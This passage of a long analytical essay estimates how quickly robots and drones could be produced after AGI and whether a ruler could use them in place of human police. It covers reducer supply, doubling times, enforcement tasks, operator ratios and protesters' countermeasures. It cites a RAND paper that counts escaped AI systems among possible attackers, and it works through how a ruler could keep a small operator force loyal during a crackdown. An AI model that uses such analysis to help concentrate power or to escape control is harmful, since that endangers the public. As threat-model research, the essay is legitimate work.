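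Parts would run short before floor space did. The world makes plenty of cameras, bearings and batteries, but far fewer high-precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. Epoch AI's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the hips, and four of another kind, called cycloidal. Current annual output is about 3 million and 2 million respectively:

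3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids

The supply of both kinds of reducer therefore limits world production to about half a million humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers got every reducer. The limit for four-legged robots is about 750,000 a year. Epoch AI based the humanoid figure on a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Hands with dozens of small motors could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, and a robot may need such hands to handcuff someone.

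The limit is less severe for a single government. A force of 200,000 humanoids would need 1.2 million planetary reducers, or 40% of a year's world output. A rich government could outbid other customers for them, but several governments could not all do so in the same year. Reducer suppliers can expand faster than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and do not need clean rooms. Epoch AI expects reducer output to quadruple by 2030 even without a rush of orders, and thinks it could grow 10-fold to 30-fold with one.

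Putting factories and parts together, it arrives at these annual rates for the end of 2030, three years after the rush begins:

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million, perhaps 20 million | No figure given |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

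The humanoid figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Even so, at 1.5 million a year the world would make 200,000 humanoids in seven weeks. A government that can buy from Chinese factories could probably go from a finished design to a large robot police force in one to two years, while one that has to build its own factories might take a year longer.

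Some forecasts are much higher. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the factories that now make about 90 million cars a year might make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd thinks production could reach a billion robots within five years of a breakthrough in abilities, though it could also take much longer. Converted car plants would provide enough floor space, but 100 million humanoids would need 600 million planetary reducers, 200 times what the world makes now. A LessWrong commenter on Todd's article adds that 1940s car plants may have been much more like bomber plants than today's car plants are like advanced robot factories.

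### How long machines would take to copy themselves

In an industrial explosion, production could grow only as fast as machines could make more machines. Forethought estimated in two ways how long the stock of machines would take to double, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

The first way is to divide the value of factories and equipment by the value they add each year. For US manufacturing in 2022:

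$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion per year ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought gives these amounts in billions, which must be a mistake, because private physical capital in the United States totals about $27 trillion. Forethought's summary table also inverts the fraction, which gives 0.48, the growth per year rather than the number of years.

The two-year figure leaves out compounding. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the stock doubles in about 1.4 years (ln 2 × 2.1). Forethought also adjusts for construction, since complex factories often take over a year to build and building them faster costs more. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour too, but Forethought expects running factories at night to more than make up for that. Better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, bringing the estimate to a year or less. The management adjustment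 is the least certain, because no one has ever run a factory with such managers.

The second way is to ask how soon a humanoid would earn back its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought supposes that a robot works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000:

$100,000 / $240,000 per year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

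That is too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. Suppose the robot's whole $100,000 price were factory costs spread over ten years. A company that had to recover those costs in two years would need to charge $500,000, and the robot would do $480,000 worth of work in that time. The two figures are roughly equal, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Forethought estimates one to two years, then halves that, assuming AI replaces the engineers and managers who may account for half of a robot's cost.

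Both methods give an estimate of about a year, but they share a generous assumption about AI and neither is precise. Forethought gives the second method less weight. It ends its appendix with a more cautious estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades", and notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand was high. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

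*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar figures to argue that the number of robots could double in months. It adds that robots' earnings need not cover the price of their replacements, because outside investors would rush to fund more. That removes the shortage of money, but even if a robot earns back its price in five months, the foundry making gears for the next one does not work any faster.

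### Input-output tables and the fastest possible growth

Binder avoids this confusion between money and machinery by counting what each industry physically needs. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

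The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find such an economy's maximum growth rate. In a simple example, an economy produces only steel and machines, labour is free, and machines never wear out. A machine in the steel mill makes 4 tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in the workshop turns 2 tonnes of steel a year into one new machine.

With 90 machines, the best plan is to put 30 in the mill and 60 in the workshop. The mill makes 120 tonnes of steel, exactly what the workshop needs to build 60 machines, so the economy grows by 67% over the year, to 150 machines. If its owners put 60 machines in the mill and 30 in the workshop, they would get only 30 new machines and leave much of the steel unused, and growth would fall to 33%.

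In von Neumann's own version, which *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* sets out, the inputs for each period have to come from the output of the period before. The fastest growth is the largest ρ for which, for every good i:

output of good i ≥ ρ × input of good i

If the workshop could use only last year's steel, the economy would grow by 56% a year (ρ = 1.56) instead of 67%. Each year, steel from the previous year's smaller mill would have to supply a larger workshop, so the owners would have to move more machines into the mill.

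*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same calculation to 398 US industries. Binder adds robots and data centres to do the work of people, but no other new technology. The table shows how the doubling time of total physical output lengthens as each row adds to the costs counted in the rows above.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
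|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Dearer mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The robots themselves have little effect on how fast the economy grows. They make up 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time at today's working hours only from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Machinery matters far more, and its share of output rises from 1.1% today to 17% in that economy. Binder also checked 18 industrial countries and found broadly similar growth rates, except in Ireland and Britain, where the data were distorted.

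Some readers on LessWrong doubted that chip production could grow so fast, because the most advanced chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder thinks chips are too small a share of the economy to hold back growth, but admits not having studied them in detail. Binder's central estimate is that one server, costing $425,000 with its building and power supply, could run about 30 robots at once. A million robots would then need about 33,000 servers costing about $14 billion, less than half the price of the robots at $30,000 each. These figures depend on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, which could be a hundred times too high or too low.

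### Why construction delays matter more as growth speeds up

Later in the series, Binder considers what happens if companies redesign production for cheap robot labour. They could do without offices and drivers' cabs, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bring back methods from as long ago as 1947 that used more workers and less equipment. The economy might then double every four to eight months. Binder calls this a "grab bag" of effects. Some of them depend on extrapolating far beyond the data, and nobody has yet tried the older methods with robots.

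Construction delays limit how much such improvements help. If each unit of capital makes a units of new capital a year, and these start work after a delay of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a = 0.8, capital doubles in about 10 months without a delay and in 14 months with a six-month delay. With a = 2, it doubles in about 4 months without the delay and in over 7 months with it. So when there is a delay, making the machines two and a half times as productive only about halves the doubling time. An AI that wanted faster growth would eventually have to shorten construction itself, which is limited by steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

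Growth would also start slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small, while electricity takes much longer. With a half-year construction delay and half of output invested, electricity generation doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year if factories run day and night, and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

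Binder assumes that robots can already do every job, so the model begins after the years of work on software and robotic hands. A force of 200,000 robots would be 1% of all robots in the model's fourth year, and ordinary factories with human staff could have built that many well before then.

### From doubling times to a fleet

If the stock of robots doubles every d years, the time it takes to grow from N₀ to N is:

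t = d × log₂(N/N₀)

Growing from 100,000 robots to 10 million takes 6.6 doublings. That is 3.3 years if each doubling takes six months, 6.6 years if it takes twelve and 13.3 years if it takes twenty-four. These times leave out the loss of robots in use, and such losses would lengthen all of them.

A company's announcements can make doubling times look much shorter than they are. The Chinese firm PrimeBOT finished its 5,000th consumer robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th two weeks later (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). Its total doubled in that time, but that doesn't show whether production was speeding up. If PrimeBOT kept making 5,000 every two weeks, its next doubling would take four weeks and the one after that eight.

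Doublings could also get shorter as robots become cheaper to make. Forethought collected studies of how costs fall as output grows, and concluded that the stock of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. For the US economy as a whole, the figure is three. Here is how long it would take to get from 100,000 robots to 10 million:

| Length of first doubling | No acceleration | Growth rate doubles every 5 doublings | Every 3 doublings | Every doubling |
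|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 years |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 24 months | 13.3 years | 9.3 years | 7.6 years | 4.0 years |

The last column is hard to believe. Starting from twelve months, the sixth doubling would take 11 days, and no one can build a factory that fast. If every doubling takes at least six months, which is about as fast as anyone now builds a large factory, the middle row becomes 3.8 to 4.7 years across the three rates of acceleration. Cheaper robots help a good deal at first, but after a few doublings construction time matters more.

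In a debate with Cotra, Lee allowed 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to at least 100 million robots. Even that timeline would fit doubling times like Forethought's and Binder's. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, so each would take one to two years.

### A million robots a month

Factories in "AI 2027" make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence arrives. If all of them were humanoids, that output would fall between the 5 to 10 million that Epoch AI finds plausible and the 15 million that it thinks would take unusual luck. But Epoch AI allows three years to reach such output, compared with one year in the scenario.

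Epoch AI projects that factories will be making 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. Output would then have to grow 60-fold in twelve months, to 12 million a year, doubling about every two months. Production of synthetic rubber, the fastest wartime case, grew less than fivefold a year. Factories would also need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times today's output of those parts.

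AI Futures Project thinks a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year at that stage, noting that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Its estimate is close to Forethought's and Binder's. Since doubling in a year is far short of growing 60-fold, nearly all the growth in the first year would have to come from converted factories, purchased parts and human workers, as it does in the scenario. A superintelligence would therefore depend heavily that year on how fast people could retool car plants and cut gears.

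The rate is easier to reach if most of the robots are simple. The world already makes 2.7 million wheeled robots and 1.3 million drones a month. For humanoids, two to three years from the first suitable design to reach the rate seems a better guess than one, even with a lot of help from AI in planning and in designing robots that need fewer precision parts.

### Civilian robots that a ruler could take over

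A ruler might be able to skip this stage by using robots that people have already bought. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. The enemies they have in mind are hostile states, criminals and AI systems that have escaped control. In one of their examples, drones and other robots carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while self-driving vehicles block the highways so emergency crews cannot get through.

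The attackers Vermeer and colleagues describe would have to find a security flaw that many robots share, but a government could order the manufacturer to send out an update the way it sends any other. The new software could reach every connected robot overnight. Engineers would still have to write and test it, so the software stage of the lag would remain, but the production stage would almost disappear.

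Not every robot would be useful. Suppose a country has a million civilian humanoids. If a third are full-size, the government can update half of those, and half of the updated ones are charged and free to leave the building, it could use about 83,000. Owners could lock up the others or remove their batteries once they heard what was happening, so the government would have one good chance at surprise. A robot built for a single job might also be too slow or too weak for police work even with new software, which is one reason Vermeer and colleagues favour specialised designs. Four-legged security robots would need fewer changes, since they already patrol.

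Chinese companies shipped over 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the Chinese government is better placed than any other to order such an update. Vermeer and colleagues worry that it could use exported robots for spying or sabotage. A ruler elsewhere who wanted to take over the same robots would need the Chinese manufacturer's help, or hackers who could take control without it.

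This shortcut becomes more valuable the later AGI arrives. If humanoid shipments grow steadily from 60,000 in 2026 to the projected 500,000 in 2030, the world will have built more than a million humanoids by the end of 2030. A ruler who gained control of an AGI in 2027 would find perhaps a sixth as many. Most of those would be small, and many would be designed for dancing.

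## Which enforcement tasks need general-purpose robots

Much of enforcement does not need a general-purpose robot, meaning one that can do most of the manual tasks a person can, in places built for people. Nobody sells such a robot yet, but police and armies already use uncrewed systems for several of the tasks below. These are vehicles with nobody aboard, steered by software or by a person at a distance.

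| Task | Machines that can help today | People it still takes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Drones, fixed cameras | Usually a pilot per drone | A view inside buildings |
| Identifying | Cameras with face recognition | Someone to check the match | Reliability with masks and poor light |
| Warning | Drones with loudspeakers | An operator | Very little |
| Dispersing a crowd | Drones that drop tear gas | Pilots, and police on the ground | A way to move people who stay put |
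| Killing | Explosive drones, armed ground robots | Usually an operator per machine | Reliable choice of targets |
| Blocking a street | Wire-laying robots, armed ground robots | Operators, and someone to decide who may pass | Hands to inspect bags and clear obstacles |
| Searching a building | Small drones, four-legged robots with cameras | An operator, then officers inside | Opening cupboards, moving furniture |
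| Arresting | None, unless the person gives up | Officers | Hands that can hold someone who struggles |
| Transporting prisoners | Self-driving vehicles, if the prisoner cooperates | Officers to load and unload | Lifting and restraining |
| Guarding prisoners | Cameras, electronic locks | Guards | Feeding, treating and separating people |

### Watching and warning

Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. The drone often arrives before a patrol car, and its operator tells the officers what to expect. Sometimes the video shows that no officer needs to go.

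The same cameras can also identify protesters. According to Scroll, an Indian news site, police in Delhi used drones to identify people at demonstrations in 2019.

In August 2026 an Istanbul police drone flashed its lights at people in the street and broadcast a message that drinking alcohol was banned there and they must leave at once. Bianet's *'This is a police drone'* (2026) reports that these drones have night vision and can follow a vehicle automatically. Another drone broadcast a warning to drinkers on the Üsküdar waterfront to leave or face legal action. The authorities need a way to carry out that threat, but it need not involve a police officer. If software can recognise a drinker's face, an AI official could take the fine from their bank account.

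### Tear gas from drones

On 30 March 2018, Israeli border police flew a drone over Palestinian protesters in Gaza and dropped about ten gas canisters from a height of 10 to 20 metres. The falling canisters injured several people, according to Business Standard's *Israeli drone drops tear gas on Gaza protesters* (2018), and a police spokesman said the force had first used the method a few weeks earlier. Two human rights organisations, INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, say a UN inquiry found that a drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital. In 2022 Israeli police began using gas drones against Israeli citizens too.

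Police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same on 13 February 2024 to farmers who were trying to march to Delhi. Scroll reports that they chose drones because drones reach further than the guns that normally fire gas shells. It was so noisy that the farmers did not realise at first that the shells were coming from above. The gas did not end the protest. Sharma's *Battleground Shambhu* describes security forces still using rubber bullets and tear gas the next day to push back farmers who were trying to advance.

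The newest case is from Albania, where protesters want Prime Minister Edi Rama to resign. *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (Sula, 2026) reports that police in the capital, Tirana, dropped tear gas from drones for the first time, and also used water cannon and ordinary gas grenades. *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, calls the use of drones probable and counts 61 people injured in the protests. 24 Orë's *Shikoni pamjet* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 police officers were on duty in Tirana that day, 28 November.

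None of these drones replaced a police line. India's Border Security Force called its gas-dropping drone a "force multiplier", and the term fits the others too. Gas makes a place unpleasant, but people can still choose to stay, and then someone has to push them back or carry them off.

### Killing from a distance

In July 2016, police in Dallas cornered a man they suspected of shooting five officers dead at the end of a protest. After hours of negotiation and an exchange of gunfire, they killed him with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot (Texas Tribune, 2016). It was the first time US police had used a robot to kill someone. Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter* confirms that the robot was remotely controlled. It could carry a bomb to the suspect but had no way of handcuffing him.

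US police could have copied this at any time since, using equipment many departments already owned, but the practice has not spread. The Dallas Observer reports that San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in 2022 to let police kill with robots in extreme cases. The board reversed the decision a week later, after a public outcry. Politics and law held police back here, but they would not restrain a ruler who controlled them.

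Ukraine has gone much further. Its ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, compared with about 22,000 in roughly the first three months of the year. Most of them carry supplies or wounded soldiers, but some fight. In *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, Noone (2026) describes how operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers hiding in small buildings behind Ukrainian lines, without needing to send in troops.

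Larger attacks are less reliable. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots. Axe expects Ukraine to keep trying because it is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. A ruler's robots, however, would usually face people with far fewer weapons than the Russian army.

### Prisoners taken by machines

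The best-documented surrender to robots took place in Kharkiv region in summer 2025. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position with explosive drones and ground robots carrying anti-tank mines. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) reports that two earlier assaults on the position by neighbouring units had failed. When another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the survivors held up a piece of cardboard to say they wanted to surrender, and aerial drones guided them to Ukrainian lines.

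Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* counts two prisoners, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports seventeen and says the robot broadcast a demand to surrender or die. The details are uncertain because the brigade supplied the original account and had an obvious interest in publicity. But the accounts agree that soldiers took custody of the prisoners, and Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered the position after the Russians surrendered.

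In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that uncrewed systems had taken an enemy position on their own "for the first time in the history of this war". A brigade had claimed the same first nine months earlier. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) said the statement was mainly a PR move. Zelensky did not name the operation, but 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests it was an assault by the Khartiia brigade with about 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. Khartiia took the position and found Russian bodies when it sent people in to secure it. There is no report that anyone surrendered.

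24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a ground robot helped Ukrainian soldiers take prisoners last winter. These cases are good evidence that machines can kill people holding a position or frighten them out of it, but not that machines can search the position or lock anyone up, because people did both.

RAND's commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) predicted that ground robots would support infantry rather than replace it for the foreseeable future. Most of the robots run on wheels or tracks, so they cannot climb and jump as a soldier can. Most also need a constant link to an operator, so they spare soldiers' lives without greatly reducing the number of people involved. The robots have taken on more combat since then, but Ukraine's military has also launched a competition for new designs, including humanoids,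 so it evidently wants more capable machines.

### The tasks that need hands

Robots can already do part of the work of blocking a street. *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a six-wheeled robot that lays wire barriers at the front. In a city, a parked lorry would serve the same purpose. With a few armed robots behind the barrier, a ruler could close a road to everyone. But most roadblocks have to let some people through, such as ambulances, food deliveries and the ruler's own officials, and someone has to look in the vehicles' boots. An AI could check papers through a camera and tell drivers to open their own boots, which would cover most cases as long as drivers cooperated.

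Searching is harder because the people who hid something will not help. A small drone can fly through a flat and film it in a minute or two, but it cannot lift a mattress or unscrew a panel.

How much physical skill an arrest takes depends on how the suspect behaves. Threats can replace a lot of it. The Russian soldiers walked into captivity because they expected to die otherwise, and a police drone could tell a suspect to put on handcuffs and get into a self-driving van. But the soldiers had just watched explosives destroy their shelter, and they had a safe place to walk to. A suspect who is drunk, deaf or too frightened to move may not obey, and someone who has decided to test the threat won't.

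If 10,000 people sat down in a square and refused to leave, human police would carry them away. If robots could do the same, working in teams of four and taking five minutes per person, 1,000 robots would clear the square in three hours and twenty minutes. A ruler with only drones could gas the protesters, but if they stayed, he or she would have to kill them or leave them there. Nonviolent protesters could deliberately force that choice.

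Transporting prisoners is easy to automate once they are in the vehicle. Guarding them mostly takes walls and locks, and many prisons already have inmates do the cooking and cleaning. An AI could watch every cell, open the doors by remote control and keep armed drones outside the fence. It would still need human guards or general-purpose robots to handle prisoners who collapsed, started a fight or refused to leave a cell. A ruler who did not care whether prisoners lived could do without much of this, so prison camps might need general-purpose robots less than ordinary prisons do.

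### Whether a regime could rule by threat alone

One argument that a government could rule by force with drones is that killing and intimidation don't require humanoid robots. By Epoch AI's estimates, factories made a thousand times as many drones as humanoids in 2025. *Automating the Kill Chain*, a newsletter essay on military robots, quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that even democratic governments might turn such weapons on their own people to seize power.

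A ruler could announce a curfew and have drones kill anyone who broke it. After the first few deaths, most people would probably stay indoors, so the ruler would not need enough drones to kill everyone. Suppose 500 armed drones can each kill one person before a march reaches the palace. Each marcher's chance of dying is 50% in a crowd of 1,000 but only 0.5% in a crowd of 100,000. The threat is therefore much weaker against a large crowd, but large crowds usually start small, and few people would want to be among the first to arrive. Protesters could avoid this problem by setting out from many places at once, as they did in Dhaka after weeks of shootings.

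Critics of this idea can reply that governing a country mostly consists of tasks other than killing. Police find out who is behind a movement by questioning people and searching their homes, and they cannot question an organiser who has been killed. Killing also makes mistakes permanent. In the earlier example of a city of 10 million, even a very accurate AI produced a list of 1,900 suspects, more than half of whom had done nothing. Police who arrested them could let the innocent ones go. A threat also works only if people who obey are clearly safer than people who don't, and if drones killed all 1,900 suspects, many families would learn that keeping quiet had not kept their relatives safe.

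The ruler also needs people to work. Drones can stop workers from leaving a power station, but they cannot detect whether an engineer is repairing a turbine or slowly ruining it. A government that people consider legitimate has to watch and punish them much less, because most follow its rules willingly. Mass killing would destroy that willingness, perhaps also among the officials and drone pilots whose relatives live in the same city.

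I think that reply is right about today's technology, but AI would weaken parts of it.

An AGI could replace some questioning by reading the messages of everyone a dead organiser had known. It could also detect a sabotaged turbine. If AI and robots did most of the work, a strike would do the ruler little harm. Legitimacy would also matter less, except to the people who still had to fly the drones. Rule by threat is therefore most plausible for a few weeks around a seizure of power, or much later, when the ruler no longer needs the population for anything.

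A mixed force of drones and human police seems more likely, because enforcers refuse some tasks more readily than others. The junior officers in Bangladesh reportedly objected to shooting protesters, and the CAPSAT unit in Madagascar urged the security forces to refuse orders to do so. Guarding a prisoner or searching a flat is much less morally troubling. Drones can already do the killing, which people are most likely to refuse, and the ruler could leave most of the work that needs hands to human police. For such a force, hardware and production would add little to the lag. The remaining work, mostly software and fielding, might take only a year or two after AGI.

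### How many operators a machine force needs

Replacing a soldier with a remote-controlled machine does not help a ruler much if the operator can still refuse orders. *Automating the Kill Chain* explains that each of the small explosive drones common in Ukraine needs its own pilot, although some can lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and chase it on their own. The essay predicts that one pilot will manage three drones, then ten, then a hundred.

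How many machines one person can manage depends on how much of the time each of them needs attention:

machines per operator = 1 / share of time a machine needs a person

A drone that someone has to steer constantly takes up all of one operator's time, a share of 1. A patrol robot that needs help for 36 seconds in every hour has a share of 0.01, so one operator could look after about 100 of them. In practice the number would be somewhat lower, because some robots would need help at the same moment.

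Round-the-clock cover takes more people than one shift. A week has 168 hours and an operator works about 40 of them, so each post needs 4.2 people, or nearly five with holidays and illness. For a force of 100,000 machines, all in use at once, the numbers are:

| Machines per operator | Operators on each shift | Operators for round-the-clock cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 420,000–500,000 |
| 3 | 33,000 | 140,000–170,000 |
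| 10 | 10,000 | 42,000–50,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 4,200–5,000 |

If each machine needs its own operator, keeping 100,000 machines running day and night takes as many people as keeping 100,000 police officers on duty. Increasing the number of machines per operator from one to ten cuts the number of operators by 90%, while going from ten to a hundred cuts only another 9% of the original number. Most of the reduction therefore comes from fairly modest autonomy, long before machines can work entirely alone.

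The number of robots one person can supervise will differ from task to task. One person can already launch thousands of drones for a light show, because software plans their paths beforehand. Watching a quiet street needs almost as little supervision. Choosing whom to shoot in a crowd takes judgement, although a ruler who didn't mind killing bystanders could leave that choice to robots early. Arrests would probably need the most supervision.

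The force would also need more operators per machine in a crisis. If an uprising raised the share of time each machine needed help from 1% to 10%, the force would need 10,000 operators at once. A ruler with 5,000 in total could call all of them in and still leave half the requests unanswered. The ruler would have to either employ enough operators for the worst crisis or let the machines act without approval when no operator was free.

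The robots would still need technicians, but a walkout would disable the force only gradually. If every technician for a force of 100,000 robots walked out, about 6% of the robots would be out of service after a day and a third after a week, assuming they could recharge themselves and failed at the rate suggested by Figure's trial at BMW. That would give the ruler several days to finish a crackdown or find new technicians.

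### Why fewer operators are easier to keep loyal

A ruler who needs 5,000 enforcers instead of 450,000 can choose them for loyalty. In the earlier example, 20,000 of the army's 100,000 soldiers were willing to shoot at protesters. They would be too few to run the force around the clock if each operator controlled ten machines, but four times as many as needed if each controlled a hundred.

A smaller force would also be cheaper to pay well. Paying each operator $200,000 a year would cost $1 billion for 5,000 people and $90 billion for 450,000. The operators could live with their families in guarded compounds, where protesters could neither threaten nor persuade them. They would never have to face a crowd in person, where they might recognise a relative.

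Partial refusal would also achieve less among robot operators than among soldiers. If half the soldiers at a set of roadblocks go home, half the roadblocks may be left open, but if half of 1,000 operators walk out, the rest can take over their machines and manage 200 each instead of 100. On a quiet day the walkout might cause only delays. During an uprising it could still make the force fail, so operators who wanted to stop a crackdown would do best to walk out once it had begun.

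However, a small group of operators has some advantages over a large army. Soldiers in distant barracks have to guess what the others will do, whereas people in one control room can see who has stopped working. Each operator would also command far more force than a soldier does. Fifty operators with a hundred armed machines each would control 5,000 machines, which could be enough to seize the palace. A ruler would probably spread the operators over several sites, require two people to approve an attack and keep a way to cut off anyone's access. These precautions would protect the ruler from a few disloyal operators, but whoever ran the system for cutting off access could use it against the ruler.

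## Whether protesters and insurgents could hold robots back

Operators can stop a machine force by walking out. Outsiders can try to blind, jam or break the machines, and protesters and soldiers have already done all three.

### Lasers, masks and burning taxis

During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators wore masks so that cameras could not identify them, and shone laser pointers at cameras and police. That November, dozens of people in Santiago, Chile, aimed lasers at a police drone until it came down. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people set fire to at least five of Waymo's driverless taxis, and the company stopped serving the area for a while.

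These methods cost almost nothing, but governments can respond to them quickly. Hong Kong's police arrested a student leader for buying laser pens, and in October 2019 the government banned masks at protests. Waymo withdrew because it had passengers and cars to protect, but a ruler who had sent robots to stop a riot would be more likely to send extra ones than to withdraw them.

### From radio jamming to cables and onboard targeting

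The war in Ukraine provides much better evidence on how long a countermeasure lasts. Many of the small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers by radio. Jammers drown out the radio signal. Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* reports a 2023 estimate by RUSI, a British defence think tank, that Russian jammers and other defences were bringing down about 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month. The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023) adds that a quadcopter lasted an average of three combat flights.

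Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept his own statistics while serving on a Ukrainian FPV drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43% of the team's flights hit their target and that enemy jamming brought down 31%. Jamming also grounded the drones of the side using it.

Russia was the first to fly FPV drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025). The signal travels through the cable, so radio jammers cannot block it. But the cable snags on obstacles and prevents the pilot from circling a target. In 2025, a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a similar radio-controlled one.

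By a rough calculation from Jajcay's figures, the cable is cheaper per hit only when jamming stops more than half of the radio flights. About 62% of the flights that jamming did not bring down hit their targets (43/69). If cable flights hit at that rate and cost $1,000 each, and radio flights cost $500, as Jajcay estimates, a hit costs about $1,600 by cable and $1,160 by radio. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, so either jamming now stops more than half of radio flights or cables have become cheaper.

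"Jamming no longer works", a Ukrainian electronic-warfare commander told Euromaidan Press. Soldiers have therefore gone back to physical defences, hanging nets over roads and shooting at drones with shotguns. Euromaidan Press's *Russia's fiber-optic drones dodge jamming, but Ukraine hunts them* describes how they detect the drones by heat and sound. The Atlantic Council warns that methods that work now may stop working.

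Onboard targeting lets a drone chase a chosen target on its own, so even without a cable it can keep going if jamming cuts its radio link near the target. Soldiers can still put up a net, or a decoy that the software misidentifies as the real target.

Long-range drones have gone through a similar cycle. Russia sends cheap decoys so that Ukraine wastes expensive air defences on them. *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026) describes Russia's growing use of jet-powered attack drones in August. Ukraine's commander-in-chief told reporters that by 6 December Ukraine was shooting down 80% of them, though he called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Only about 10% of Ukraine's strike drones reach their targets, according to RUSI research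 reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Both countries keep attacking because they can sustain losing most of what they send.

### How many losses a fleet can absorb

If a fleet loses a fixed share of its machines each month, it stops growing when losses equal production:

fleet a state can sustain = monthly production / monthly loss rate

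At 5% monthly losses, a fleet of 100,000 needs 5,000 new machines a month.

| Monthly losses | New machines a month to keep 100,000 | Fleet that 5,000 new machines a month can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The world already makes over a million drones a month, so breaking 5,000 a month would do little to a drone fleet. But 5,000 a month is the world's entire projected output of humanoids for 2026, so breaking that many could seriously weaken an early humanoid force. It would do little to a humanoid force a few years later, because 5,000 is only 4% of the monthly output that Epoch AI thinks factories could clearly reach by the end of 2030.

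Losses also slow the build-up. If factories deliver 10,000 robots a month and the ruler deploys them at once, the force reaches 100,000 in ten months without losses and in thirteen and a half with 5% monthly losses. With 10% monthly losses, it approaches that number but never reaches it. But the ruler could avoid this by keeping the robots in warehouses until there were enough.

Each side's ability to continue depends on what it pays per machine destroyed:

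cost to the resistance = cost per attempt / chance of success

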